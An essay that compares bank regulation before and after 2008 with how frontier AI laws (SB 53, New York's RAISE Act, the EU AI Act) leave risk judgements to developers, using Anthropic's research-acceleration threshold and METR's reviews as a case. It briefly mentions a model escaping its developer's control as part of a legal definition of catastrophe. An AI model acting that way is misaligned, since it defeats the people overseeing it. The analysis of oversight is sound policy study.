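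Michael Power's essay "The risk management of nothing", in Risk&Regulation, is about banks' internal controls. During the 1990s banks adopted enterprise-wide risk management so that departments would stop looking at risks in isolation. Power suspects that it distracted managers in a new way, by keeping them busy with controls and paper trails. This work is more comfortable than a good stress test, because each small task gives people a sense of having fixed something, while a stress test questions the assumptions on which the business rests. Power also argues that because each bank managed risk through its own controls, nobody could see the risks that came from the connections between banks.

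These explanations lead us to expect different things:

| Explanation | What we should find if it is right |
|---|---|
| Broad principles caused the failures | Regulators with detailed rules did better, and the FSA was lax wherever it relied on principles |
| Faith in markets and political pressure did | Supervisors deferred to banks under any rulebook, and were stricter where politicians wanted them to be |
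| Delegation without capacity or challenge did | Oversight decayed wherever regulators delegated without checking, and held up where they could check |
| The FSA used principles too little | The parts of the FSA that used them intensively got better results |
| Attention to documented systems did | Firms failed with their paperwork in order, and more supervision of the same kind didn't help |

More than one of these explanations can be true. A regulator that trusts markets will see little reason to hire more supervisors, so Turner's explanation may account for the shortages Ford describes.

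### Detailed rules in the United States

The usual defence of principles is that American regulators had detailed rules and did no better. Black made this argument in Risk&Regulation in late 2008, pointing out that the SEC, with its "highly rules-based approach", had also failed to prevent the crisis, which had put an end to the investment banks the agency supervised.

The SEC is a poor example of failure under detailed rules. Much of its work did rest on such rules, but it supervised the investment banks under its voluntary 2004 programme, which Ford herself treats as principles-based. Nobody can fairly use that programme's failure as evidence about both principles and detailed rules.

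American commercial banks provide a better test because they had to meet fixed minimum ratios of capital to both total and risk-weighted assets. Washington Mutual, a large mortgage lender, still met its capital requirements when a run brought it down in September 2008, in the largest bank failure in American history. Citigroup, which needed $45 billion of capital from the government, had sponsored investment vehicles whose assets largely fell outside the total-assets ratio, a common way around a bright-line rule.

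The SEC also missed Bernard Madoff's fraud, in which he paid investors with other investors' money. Nobody had to interpret a principle to know that this was illegal. Ford cites the SEC's internal watchdog, which found that inexperienced or unsuitable staff had failed to verify information or respond to warning signs. More precise rules would have made little difference because the examiners didn't check the facts.

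Ford makes two further arguments that the crisis does not discredit principles. The most alarming products were sold privately, outside the main body of securities regulation, and the worst failures came from gaps in the law, such as the weak regulation of rating agencies. Both points help defend principles-based securities regulation, which is her subject, but they do little for the FSA's case because it had full legal authority over Northern Rock, RBS and HBOS.

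### One set of principles, two kinds of supervision

The FSA applied the same eleven principles in retail and wholesale supervision, but it was much more demanding with firms that sold to the public than with large banks. If the principles themselves had made supervisors lax, the FSA should have been lax with both.

This also helps to separate the two halves of Turner's explanation. One belief he criticised was that open markets protect consumers better than product controls do. But since 2004 the FSA had been examining how firms designed their retail products. It evidently set aside its faith in markets when politicians and the public wanted protection, which suggests that politics mattered more than economic theory. The comparison isn't perfect, because retail conduct is also easier to check than a bank's soundness.

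The FSA's behaviour after the crisis also suggests that its principles were compatible with both deferential and intrusive supervision. Black found that the FSA kept its principles and the general character of its rulebook but supervised large firms very differently. It increased its supervisory staff by 30%. Between October 2008 and January 2010, it interviewed 332 candidates for influential posts and rejected 25, whereas it had previously treated approval largely as paperwork.

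Black's stronger claim, that the FSA should have used principles more, requires the retail approach to have been effective as well as strict. The evidence that it was effective is weak. In 2010 the new coalition government criticised the FSA for paying too little attention to retail regulation, as Black acknowledges. And while Treating Customers Fairly was running, banks were still selling payment protection insurance to people who could never have claimed on it. The banks have since paid more than £38 billion in compensation, in the most expensive mis-selling scandal in British history.

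Banks had sold many of those policies before the programme began, so the programme can't have caused all the misconduct. In 2011 the banks argued in the High Court that they shouldn't have to compensate customers for breaching broad principles if they had followed the detailed rules on selling insurance. The court sided with the FSA, so in this case the principles did more to make banks compensate customers than to prevent the misconduct.

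### Canada's cap on assets

Canada is the hardest case to reconcile with the view that principles-based regulation caused the supervisory failures. Its bank supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), also described its approach as principles-based, and it let the largest banks use their own models under Basel II. No Canadian bank failed in the crisis, and the government did not have to buy shares in any of them.

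OSFI also had a bright-line rule that a bank's total assets, including some off-balance-sheet commitments, could normally be no more than 20 times its capital. The cap was in effect a leverage ratio, so banks' own risk estimates didn't affect it. Under this cap, Northern Rock's £113.5 billion of assets in June 2007 would have required about £5.7 billion of capital, roughly twice its minimum under Basel I and almost four times its minimum under Basel II. The bank would have had to grow much more slowly or ask its shareholders for a lot more money, instead of promising them a higher dividend.

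Ford, though a supporter of principles, suggests that capital requirements might work best as bright-line rules. She thinks rules make sense where a requirement is easy to describe and verify, fairly stable, and a good proxy for the wider goal. A cap on assets easily meets all but the last of these conditions. It is less clear whether it is a good proxy for safety, since it ignores how risky the assets are. OSFI also kept some discretion and could let a bank's assets reach 23 times its capital.

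Canada differed from Britain in several ways besides its hard limit, so its experience does not show that principles work if a regulator adds one. Its government bought about C$69 billion of insured mortgages from lenders during the crisis, which gave them cash they could not raise in markets. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a left-leaning think tank, later estimated that all public support, including loans from the American central bank, peaked at C$114 billion. Six large banks dominated the market and faced little foreign competition, so they had less need to take risks to make good profits. Borrowers with small deposits had to have mortgage insurance, most of it backed by the government. Canadian house prices also fell only briefly.

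How banks raised their money may have mattered more than any of this. In *Why Are Canadian Banks More Resilient?* (2009), Lev Ratnovski of the International Monetary Fund and Rocco Huang of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia compared 72 large banks in rich countries and found that those relying more on deposits and less on wholesale markets did better. They also found that Canadian banks had a high share of deposits. This fits what happened to Northern Rock, and a cap on assets doesn't restrict where a bank borrows.

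Comparisons with other countries also make the cap look less decisive. American commercial banks had a similar cap, and some failed. Australia's supervisor used broad standards and had no such cap, and its large banks survived, though with government guarantees for their borrowing.

Canada also had a serious regulatory failure, in a different market. In August 2007 investors stopped buying about C$32 billion of asset-backed commercial paper, a form of short-term debt backed by other loans. Ford explains that sellers had relied on an exemption from securities regulation for paper that matured within a year and had an approved credit rating. The exemption was a precise rule that left the judgement of quality to rating agencies. Black later described this kind of weakness in enrolment.

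### Delegation without an outside check

Ford calls banks' inadequate capital under Basel II "virtually a laboratory experiment" in the failure of decentralised risk assessment. She argues that, without outside discipline, banks' models left them with far too little capital and put the financial system at enormous risk.

Comparing the crisis to a laboratory overstates the evidence in two ways. First, there was no control group of banks using the same models under much stronger supervision, so the crisis is evidence only about delegation without the proper checks that Ford recommends. Second, Basel II's loan formula had barely taken effect when the crisis began, so the crisis hardly tested it. Ford's argument applies better to the older trading models and to the American investment banks, which had been using the Basel standards since joining the SEC's programme.

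Ford has other evidence from an unrelated part of American law. A company accused of breaking securities law can sometimes settle by promising to reform and paying for an independent monitor to oversee the changes. In 2008 Ford and David Hess studied how this worked in practice, partly by interviewing monitors and compliance consultants.

Officials often copied the terms of earlier settlements without adapting them to the company. The monitors they chose tended to be former prosecutors, who had credibility with the government but little experience of changing how a company behaves. Some monitors investigated the company's culture, while others working under almost identical terms considered it outside their job. Monitors couldn't learn from one another because their reports were confidential, and prosecutors seldom studied the results. One interviewee said of the outcomes that "maybe nobody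 knows, because there's nobody out there evaluating these things".

Ford explains this mainly by incentives. The company wanted a narrow inquiry, the monitor came to see the company as a client, and the prosecutor wanted to close the file, so no one involved gained much from asking harder questions. Because the study didn't measure whether the companies broke the law again, it doesn't show how much the weak oversight mattered. But it supports her claim that delegated oversight tends to weaken when everyone involved wants to avoid trouble, and its evidence comes from a country known for detailed rules and tough enforcement.

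### Whether "it was badly implemented" can be refuted

Ford (2011) says in *Macro- and Micro-Level Effects on Responsive Financial Regulation* that financial regulators applied partial delegation so poorly that it could "hardly resemble the theoretical original". She also repeats a joke from a 2009 event in honour of Gunther Teubner, a German legal theorist, that he had caused the financial crisis because so many people had adopted his theory.

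Ford is right that few regulators had followed anyone's theory closely. However, if scholars credit a method with its successes and blame its failures on the people using it, no evidence can count against the method. If bad implementation excuses principles in Britain, it also excuses detailed rules in the United States, because the SEC's examiners implemented their rules badly in the Madoff case. The American comparison would then help neither side.

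The claim becomes testable if its defenders specify in advance what good implementation requires. Ford lists enough staff, reliable information about the industry, independent scrutiny of that information and a healthy scepticism. Several findings would then count against her:

- Supervisors who met these conditions relied on banks' own assessments and missed dangerous risks about as often as supervisors who did not.
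- Regulators without these conditions did well with detailed rules, which would mean that rules need less from the people who enforce them.
- Regulators could not maintain the conditions through a long boom.

There is some evidence of the first. American regulators kept examiners permanently inside Citigroup, and German supervisors approved banks' loan models one portfolio at a time, but the banks' estimates were still too low. A defender of Ford could reply that these supervisors weren't sceptical enough. The defender may be right, but the argument becomes circular if we judge scepticism only by whether supervisors prevented a failure. A fair test would use evidence recorded before the crisis, such as how often supervisors rejected a model or demanded extra capital while profits were high.

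I know of no good test in banking that isolates the effect of how much skill a rule requires. Canada and the United States both had a fixed limit on assets, but they differed in too many other ways for a comparison to show that effect.

The third is the most troubling for principles-based regulation, and much of the evidence comes from Ford herself. She argues that reason-giving works badly in a boom, and that regulators' budgets may come under pressure then because nothing seems to be wrong. The FSA cut staff in the department responsible for large banks in the years before the crisis. Ford thinks that keeping such a system honest takes constant effort, possibly more than is "politically palatable". If the conditions the approach depends on tend to disappear when they are most needed, bad implementation is a predictable weakness that its designers should have allowed for. Ford largely accepts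 this. She asks fellow scholars to design safeguards against foreseeable human failings, and to find out whether new governance still does some good when a regulator adopts only part of it.

### Which causal claims survive

Principles-based regulation was neither necessary nor sufficient for failure. American commercial banks failed under fixed ratios and detailed rules, while Canadian and Australian banks came through the crisis under supervisors who relied heavily on broad standards.

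Principles may still have made things worse in Britain. A supervisor who wanted Northern Rock to grow more slowly had no numerical limit to cite, and a cap like Canada's would have provided one. But a numerical limit can also give supervisors an excuse not to act. The SEC's staff behaved as though they couldn't ask Bear Stearns for more capital while it stayed above the 10% minimum.

The best-supported claim is narrower than any of the general explanations. Banks' own estimates tended to be too low when they determined the banks' capital and supervisors had no effective check that was independent of them. The evidence comes mainly from the German loan data and the studies of trading models. The claim doesn't depend on whether the surrounding rules were broad or, like the Basel formula, extremely precise.

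Political pressure is also a plausible cause, since it explains why one regulator treated retail firms and large banks so differently, but the evidence comes from only that regulator. The evidence for Ford's explanation is mixed. A lack of staff and attention clearly mattered at Northern Rock and in the SEC's programme, but Citigroup and HBOS had plenty of contact with their supervisors. Her suggestion that more diverse and independent voices would have helped remains almost untested, because no major regulator had tried it on a large scale. Power's criticism fits Bear Stearns, which met its formal requirements until the week it collapsed, but he says the effect of risk management on managers' attention needs careful empirical study.

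## Where AI rules leave the risk judgement to the developer

Like capital requirements, AI rules must settle who estimates the risk, who can check the estimate, and what happens if it is wrong. In December 2026, the rules that matter most to frontier developers are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and the European Union's AI Act with its code of practice.

### California's SB 53

SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, defines precisely who must comply. According to the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of the duties fall on developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million. It also defines catastrophic risk fairly precisely. A single incident would have to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of property damage. It would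 also have to involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

The law is much less specific about how developers should prevent such an incident. Each large developer must publish and follow a framework that "describes how the large frontier developer approaches" ten subjects, including the capability thresholds at which a model could become dangerous. The developer chooses those thresholds, tests its own models against them and decides whether its safeguards are good enough. It must also describe its approach to using outside evaluators, but on the wording alone it could apparently comply by saying it uses none.

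Judging from the wording of the two sets of rules, this division of labour resembles Basel II, in which regulators wrote an exact formula and banks supplied the estimates that went into it. But an FSA supervisor could in theory have used Principle 4, on adequate financial resources, to reject a bank's own estimate, whereas SB 53 contains no matching duty to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. The legislature observed that safety depends partly on developers "taking due care", but it put this in the findings rather than the obligations.

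A developer can also change its framework without anyone's permission. If the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company that finds a threshold inconvenient can therefore openly raise the threshold and remain in compliance.

Outsiders learn about a developer's judgement mainly from what it publishes. When it releases a new model, it must summarise its risk assessments and say how involved outside evaluators were. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using its models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it proposes. It may redact public documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but must describe the redactions and keep the full text for five years. The law gives no official a routine power to inspect a developer or test its models, but it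 protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger or a violation to the authorities.

Only the attorney general can seek a penalty, which can't exceed $1 million per violation. For the smallest company covered by these duties, that is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. A developer can be penalised for a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. A court could therefore reject a careless assessment, but would find it harder to reject one that was sincere, professionally done and wrong, as many banks' estimates were before 2008.

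### New York's RAISE Act

New York nearly adopted a stricter approach. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited developers from deploying a model that would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". This was a principle in the FSA's sense, and a court could have found a breach even if the developer had judged the risk reasonable.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Lawyers' usual complaint about the FSA's principles was the same. The amendments, which Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, dropped the prohibition instead of specifying what made a risk unreasonable, and brought the law close to California's. Cooley's *New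 York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) calls the result a substantial overhaul. Developers gained certainty, mostly because the state gave up the power to judge their conclusions about risk.

The final version of New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). According to the law firm Davis Polk, large developers will have to implement, publish and follow their own frameworks, as in California. The deal announced in December cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

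New York went further than California in one respect. Its amended act gives the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises the state's banks and insurers, broad powers to make and enforce rules. The department could use these powers to specify more precisely what the frameworks must contain. It is not known whether it will, but it has experience of examining companies that know more about their risks than it does.

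### The EU's AI Act and code of practice

The AI Act puts a more substantive duty on developers. If a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10^25 operations, Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate that risk, report serious incidents and keep the model adequately secure. These duties are principles, since the Act does not specify how much mitigation is enough.

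The Safety and Security chapter of the code of practice, published in July 2025, requires every signatory to examine four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the developer sets measurable tiers, mostly based on what a model can do, and explains which would be unacceptable. It must leave a safety margin, and it can go ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. The developer therefore still decides whether the risks are acceptable, but it must commit in advance to a way of deciding.

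The code also calls for outside evaluation unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or the developer has searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. The developer gives the European Commission's AI Office nearly unredacted copies of its framework and its report on each model. The Commission can request more information, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw the model.

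Signing the code is voluntary. Signatories can rely on it to show that they meet the Act's duties, while others must show that their own methods are adequate. The FSA gave firms a similar choice when it let them rely on confirmed guidance for protection. Most of the leading Western developers signed, but Meta refused and xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | AI Act and code |
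|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the danger threshold? | Developer | Developer, subject to any state rules | Developer, for four named risks and any others it identifies |
| Who measures the model? | Developer | Developer | Developer, normally with outside evaluators |
| Who accepts the remaining risk? | Developer | Developer | Developer, but the Commission can disagree |
| Who can check? | Attorney general, through the courts; emergency office receives summaries | Department of Financial Services | AI Office, which can also test the model |
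| What is the largest fine? | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| When does it apply? | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

For a developer with $10 billion of revenue, the maximum European fine is $300 million, or 300 times what California could seek for one violation. The Commission would also need the expertise to use its powers. The FSA had all the legal authority it needed over Northern Rock and still failed to supervise it adequately.

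### An early dispute, and the threat from Washington

Nobody has had long to enforce these rules. The first public dispute over SB 53 came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity capability as high. The Midas Project said OpenAI's framework required safeguards for such a model and that the company had not put them in place. OpenAI denied any violation. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously for long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do so.

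OpenAI may have been right about what it meant, but it had written the requirement, measured the model and then interpreted the requirement itself. When Citigroup disagreed with the FSA about what a principle demanded, the regulator was at least interpreting its own text. In California, a vague framework is safer for a company than a clear one, because an official who wants to enforce it has to persuade a court that the company has misunderstood a document it wrote itself.

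The state laws also face a challenge from the federal government. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that, according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), directs federal agencies to challenge state laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard". The order can't overturn a state law without a court ruling or federal legislation. SB 53 gives way to federal law wherever the two conflict. It also allows California to accept federal incident reporting in place of its own if the federal standard is at least as strict.

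### A threshold of two

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, exercises this kind of judgement in applying a threshold for when AI is greatly speeding up AI research. It wants to know when that happens because each model could then help build a more capable successor before anyone has properly assessed the risks.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the version of the threshold in force since July 2026. Anthropic crosses it when it observes capabilities improving, or expects them to improve, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the work. It must also be plausible that research automation, rather than something like more computing power, explains the increase.

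The threshold is part of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which the company describes as a "voluntary framework". Anthropic published a separate document in December 2025 to comply with SB 53. SB 53 also doesn't include faster research among the catastrophes it defines, although the EU's code lists the ability to automate AI research as a possible source of systemic risk. The case is therefore good evidence of how a developer applies its own threshold, but it doesn't show how a state would enforce one.

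To apply the number two, Anthropic has to decide how to measure progress, which past period to compare it with, how to separate AI's contribution from other causes, and what to expect of models that don't exist yet, so the number is less of a bright-line rule than it looks.

Anthropic has sometimes made its risk judgements on thin evidence. In February 2026 it argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any of its less capable models, automating research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed the argument and agreed with the conclusion, but found the evidence inadequate to support it (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR criticised for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. The company had also counted one missing answer as a "no", an error that favoured its conclusion, though one answer proves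 little.

Working out the cause of an improvement is harder still. When a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, showed an unusually large jump in ability, Anthropic interviewed the people involved and attributed the jump to human research. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a blog post about the jump, quotes the company's admission that the interviews were its most direct evidence but also the evidence it was "least able to substantiate publicly".

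### What Anthropic reported in August

By August 2026 Anthropic's figures were close to its threshold for automated research. That month the company published a new risk report of 186 pages, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence, because its models now scored near the maximum on its best tests. The contents page of its *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated research among the changes since February. The company had issued five versions of its policy between February and July.

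The public and private versions of the report differed in emphasis. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, writes that the public version described AI as making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

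In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. No available method can measure research progress finely enough to detect a 1.5% shortfall from the threshold. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

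### What METR measured and what it could see

METR published that review on 5 November, together with a larger study based on much greater access. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts METR's effort at the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks. METR interviewed Anthropic's staff about fifteen times and examined data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. It took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

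Most of the team concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. The main public evidence is an index that combines many tests of ability:

- In the main analysis, scores since October 2025 rose 1.9 times as fast as before. The 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, but it covered only the uncertainty in each model's score.
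- Other reasonable methods gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fitted the data about equally well.
- When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less tuned to these tests than its rivals'.
- Taking everything into account, METR would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3.

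As with banks' trading models, different defensible methods can give very different answers, and a developer could pick the one that suited it. The result also depends on the baseline. Anthropic's threshold refers to the fastest sustained rate in the past, whereas METR compared recent progress with a period that included a relatively slow stretch, so double METR's baseline rate may be less than double the fastest past rate.

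METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If the overall rate has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times its old level. Whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold depends on whether it must count all the acceleration or only AI's share. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study and did not see the unredacted version, read the policy as covering overall progress and thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

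Readers can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, with the stated aim of removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The concern is reasonable, since explaining how Anthropic had doubled its pace might help a less careful competitor do the same. But it also means that the case for hiding evidence of dangerous acceleration grows stronger as the evidence gets better.

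Under new terms, METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where they depended on redacted material. It controlled its own methods, and Anthropic could not veto its findings. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), an October review of another part of the August report, was subject to an older agreement that let Anthropic block publication altogether, though the company made no redactions. Even under the new terms, Anthropic could refuse individual requests for information, and METR did not test the unreleased models itself or ask to.

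### Crossing on expectations

Cotra reports that early in November, Anthropic told prospective investors it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this judgement on its overall rate of progress and what it expected of future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

The policy allows this because either an observation or an expectation is enough. Declaring early based on a forecast can be the cautious choice, but the same flexibility makes the date hard to dispute. METR thought the July models might already have qualified. Anthropic announced the crossing almost four months later for a different reason, without conceding that its August statement had been wrong.

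This case differs from the German loan data because researchers could check those banks' estimates against actual defaults, while METR had no such outcome to compare with Anthropic's estimate. METR also agreed that the risk was low in its reviews of both the February and August reports. A bank with little capital nearly always benefits from reporting less risk, whereas an AI company preparing to sell shares might benefit from telling investors that its research is accelerating. The case shows how much discretion Anthropic had, but not that it used that discretion to mislead anyone.

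### Who gives the vague terms their meaning

Most people who can interpret "catastrophic risk" or "adequate" safeguards belong to a small interpretive community, and developers were its first members. The California legislature found that frameworks were already an industry practice among the major companies, then made them a legal duty. SB 53 also requires each framework to describe how the developer incorporates "industry-consensus best practices", so a company will learn partly from its competitors what it must do to comply.

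Evaluators have nearly as much influence. METR, then called ARC Evals, helped develop the idea of a responsible scaling policy in 2023. It now publishes reviews of particular developers and a regularly updated comparison of companies' policies, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It therefore helps describe what a normal framework contains and judge whether a company has followed its own. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it has given a METR team access like that of an employee. It is also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. Consultants spread similar compliance systems among FSA-regulated firms, and they could do the same among AI developers, though it is too soon to know.

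Several government bodies could shape the terms. Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models by agreement with developers. The EU's AI Office has legal powers and sees all the signatories' reports, so it can compare their thresholds, which METR can do only where companies allow it. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the law's main definitions each year, but those definitions concern who is covered, not how much risk is acceptable.

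Standards bodies may eventually matter more than any of them. European standards organisations are working on technical standards for the AI Act. Once the Commission accepts one that covers these duties, a developer that follows it will be presumed to comply with the law. Company experts often do much of the work on technical standards, because they have the knowledge and their employers are willing to pay for their time. This raises the same worry that Black had about trade associations writing guidance for the FSA.

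Ford wanted regulators to take part in such a community as active sceptics. METR has partly filled that role by publicly criticising the evidence in Anthropic's February report and the wording of the August one. But METR can't compel a company to answer or fine it for refusing, and it needs developers to keep inviting it back. The people who would be harmed by a catastrophe have little part in these discussions, just as consumers had little part when firms and the FSA worked out what "fairly" meant.

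### Which of Black's paradoxes appear

The paradox of trust, in which a regime needs the trust it is supposed to create, is the easiest to see. Anthropic probably would not have shown METR its secrets without some trust in it, and METR had to trust the company not to withhold the most important ones. Everyone else has to trust METR, which, Brinsa reports, acknowledged that readers were relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Readers also have to trust that Anthropic knows whether its safeguards work, as well as that it is honest about them. In August, Anthropic also disclosed an eleven-month gap in the filters meant to stop people from using its models for chemical or biological weapons. It had not noticed the gap earlier, so even a sincere statement during those months that the filters were working would have been false.

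The paradox of interpretation, in which general words take on a more specific meaning that only insiders know, appears here in a modified form. On London's junior market, insiders knew a number that the written rule left out. Anthropic published its number, but outsiders can't see most of the evidence they would need to judge whether the company has reached it.

Communication has also become difficult under AI rules. The FSA confused firms by explaining its principles in too many speeches and letters, whereas in AI the developer writes most of the documents. Anyone who wants to hold Anthropic to its threshold must follow a policy that changed five times in five months, a separate compliance framework, two long risk reports and METR's reviews of those reports.

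There is much less evidence for the paradox of compliance, in which fear of liability makes firms cautious and alike. Developers' frameworks already shared many elements before any law required them, and a fine of $1 million is unlikely to make a company with billions in revenue more cautious. The paradox of enforcement depends on how a regulator punishes breaches, so it will remain untested until a regulator tries to punish one. OpenAI's dispute with the Midas Project suggests that the first defendant will probably say that its own framework was ambiguous.

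The texts and the Anthropic case offer little evidence on ethics, meaning whether managers come to treat a breach as one more acceptable business risk, or on the paradox of internal management, in which principles give more work to compliance staff who may lack the authority to do it. SB 53 requires large developers to give staff who work on these risks an anonymous reporting channel, and to share their reports with directors every quarter, except where a director is accused. Sam McCandlish, the officer responsible for Anthropic's scaling policy, is a co-founder, so he probably has more influence than a compliance officer on a bank's trading floor. But a founder also has more to lose from a delay, and the public record doesn't show whether anyone below him could have changed the wording of the August report.

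## Which post-crisis banking reforms could be applied to AI developers

After 2008, bank regulators wanted someone at the bank or its supervisor to be able to stop a bad decision. They also limited how far a bank could use its own estimates to lower its capital requirement, so that less would depend on someone stopping a bad decision.

People who propose AI rules have seldom modelled them on these reforms. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares AI with aviation, cars and drugs. Schuett and colleagues cite Black and Ford to support general arguments about rules and principles. The closest comparisons are in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* and *Who Can Say No?*. In 2023 Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman also proposed an international AI board modelled partly on the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators. None of this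 makes the case for copying particular reforms. An AI version of the leverage ratio, for example, is extrapolated from banking and needs its own justification.

### Supervisors who question results

After the crisis, the FSA no longer thought it enough to check that a large bank had the right committees and reporting lines. Black explains that supervisors now had to understand how the bank made its money, anticipate what might go wrong and form their own view of its senior managers' judgements. The FSA had devoted roughly 60% of its resources to conduct and 40% to financial soundness, and it reversed those shares.

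Northern Rock's failure showed the FSA that its supervisors might not be doing what it thought they were. The FSA then required its Risk Division, previously a peripheral department, to approve every supervisory plan. Someone from the division had to attend the most important supervisory meetings, and the division's view of each person's contribution counted towards promotion.

The FSA's 30% increase in supervisory staff and its rejection of 25 of 332 candidates for influential posts measure its effort rather than its results. A rejected candidate might have run the bank well, and the new approach had not faced another crisis when the government abolished the FSA in 2013.

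There is better evidence from the United States that closer supervision helps. Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser (2020) used the fact that Federal Reserve supervisors spend more time on the largest banks in their district. A bank of a given size therefore gets more attention if the other banks in its district are small. The banks that got more attention had less risky loans and steadier results, and they didn't grow more slowly or earn less.

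An AI regulator would have far fewer companies to supervise than the FSA, which had tens of thousands. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) counts roughly five frontier developers and suggests that government staff could assess them faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors. But the agency would need enough staff to finish its assessments on time. Under a framework that OpenAI proposed, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation would evaluate each model before release. The Institute points out that the Center couldn't block a release, and that a developer could go ahead if the Center missed its deadline.

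### Evaluators who work inside the company

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a possible American law that would include "embedded evaluators", outsiders with roughly the access of an employee. Anthropic has voluntarily begun working with some. In September 2026, leading developers signed a voluntary accord at the White House that recommends similar steps.

American regulators have kept examiners permanently inside the largest banks for decades. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out what had gone wrong with its supervision. The people he interviewed described a culture of deference towards the banks. One said they had seen regulatory capture set in within three weeks of starting the job. Examiners get better information by working inside a bank, but they also see its staff every day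 and need their help. Regulators can rotate examiners to limit this problem. AI evaluators have even more reason to be agreeable when they work at a developer's invitation and the developer can decline to invite them back.

It also matters who picks the evaluator. Anthropic's policy framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would require each frontier developer to engage at least one independent evaluator, who would publish a review of the developer's tests and risk reports. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Anthropic also proposed a system for rating and assigning evaluators, to stop companies from choosing the most lenient. After the financial crisis, Congress considered a similar system for assigning credit rating agencies but left the decision to the SEC, which studied the idea and never adopted it.

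The best evidence for having regulators assign auditors comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment in which the regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution. However, an evaluator's opinion about catastrophic risk is much harder to recheck than a pollution reading, which a second visit can confirm.

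### What Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors did with what they knew

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups and their investors, failed in March 2023. It had put much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds that lost value when interest rates rose. By the end of 2022, the bonds it intended to hold until they matured were worth about $15 billion less than its balance sheet showed, nearly as much as its entire equity of about $16 billion. On 9 March depositors withdrew $42 billion, and the bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the next day. Together that was more than 80% of its deposits.

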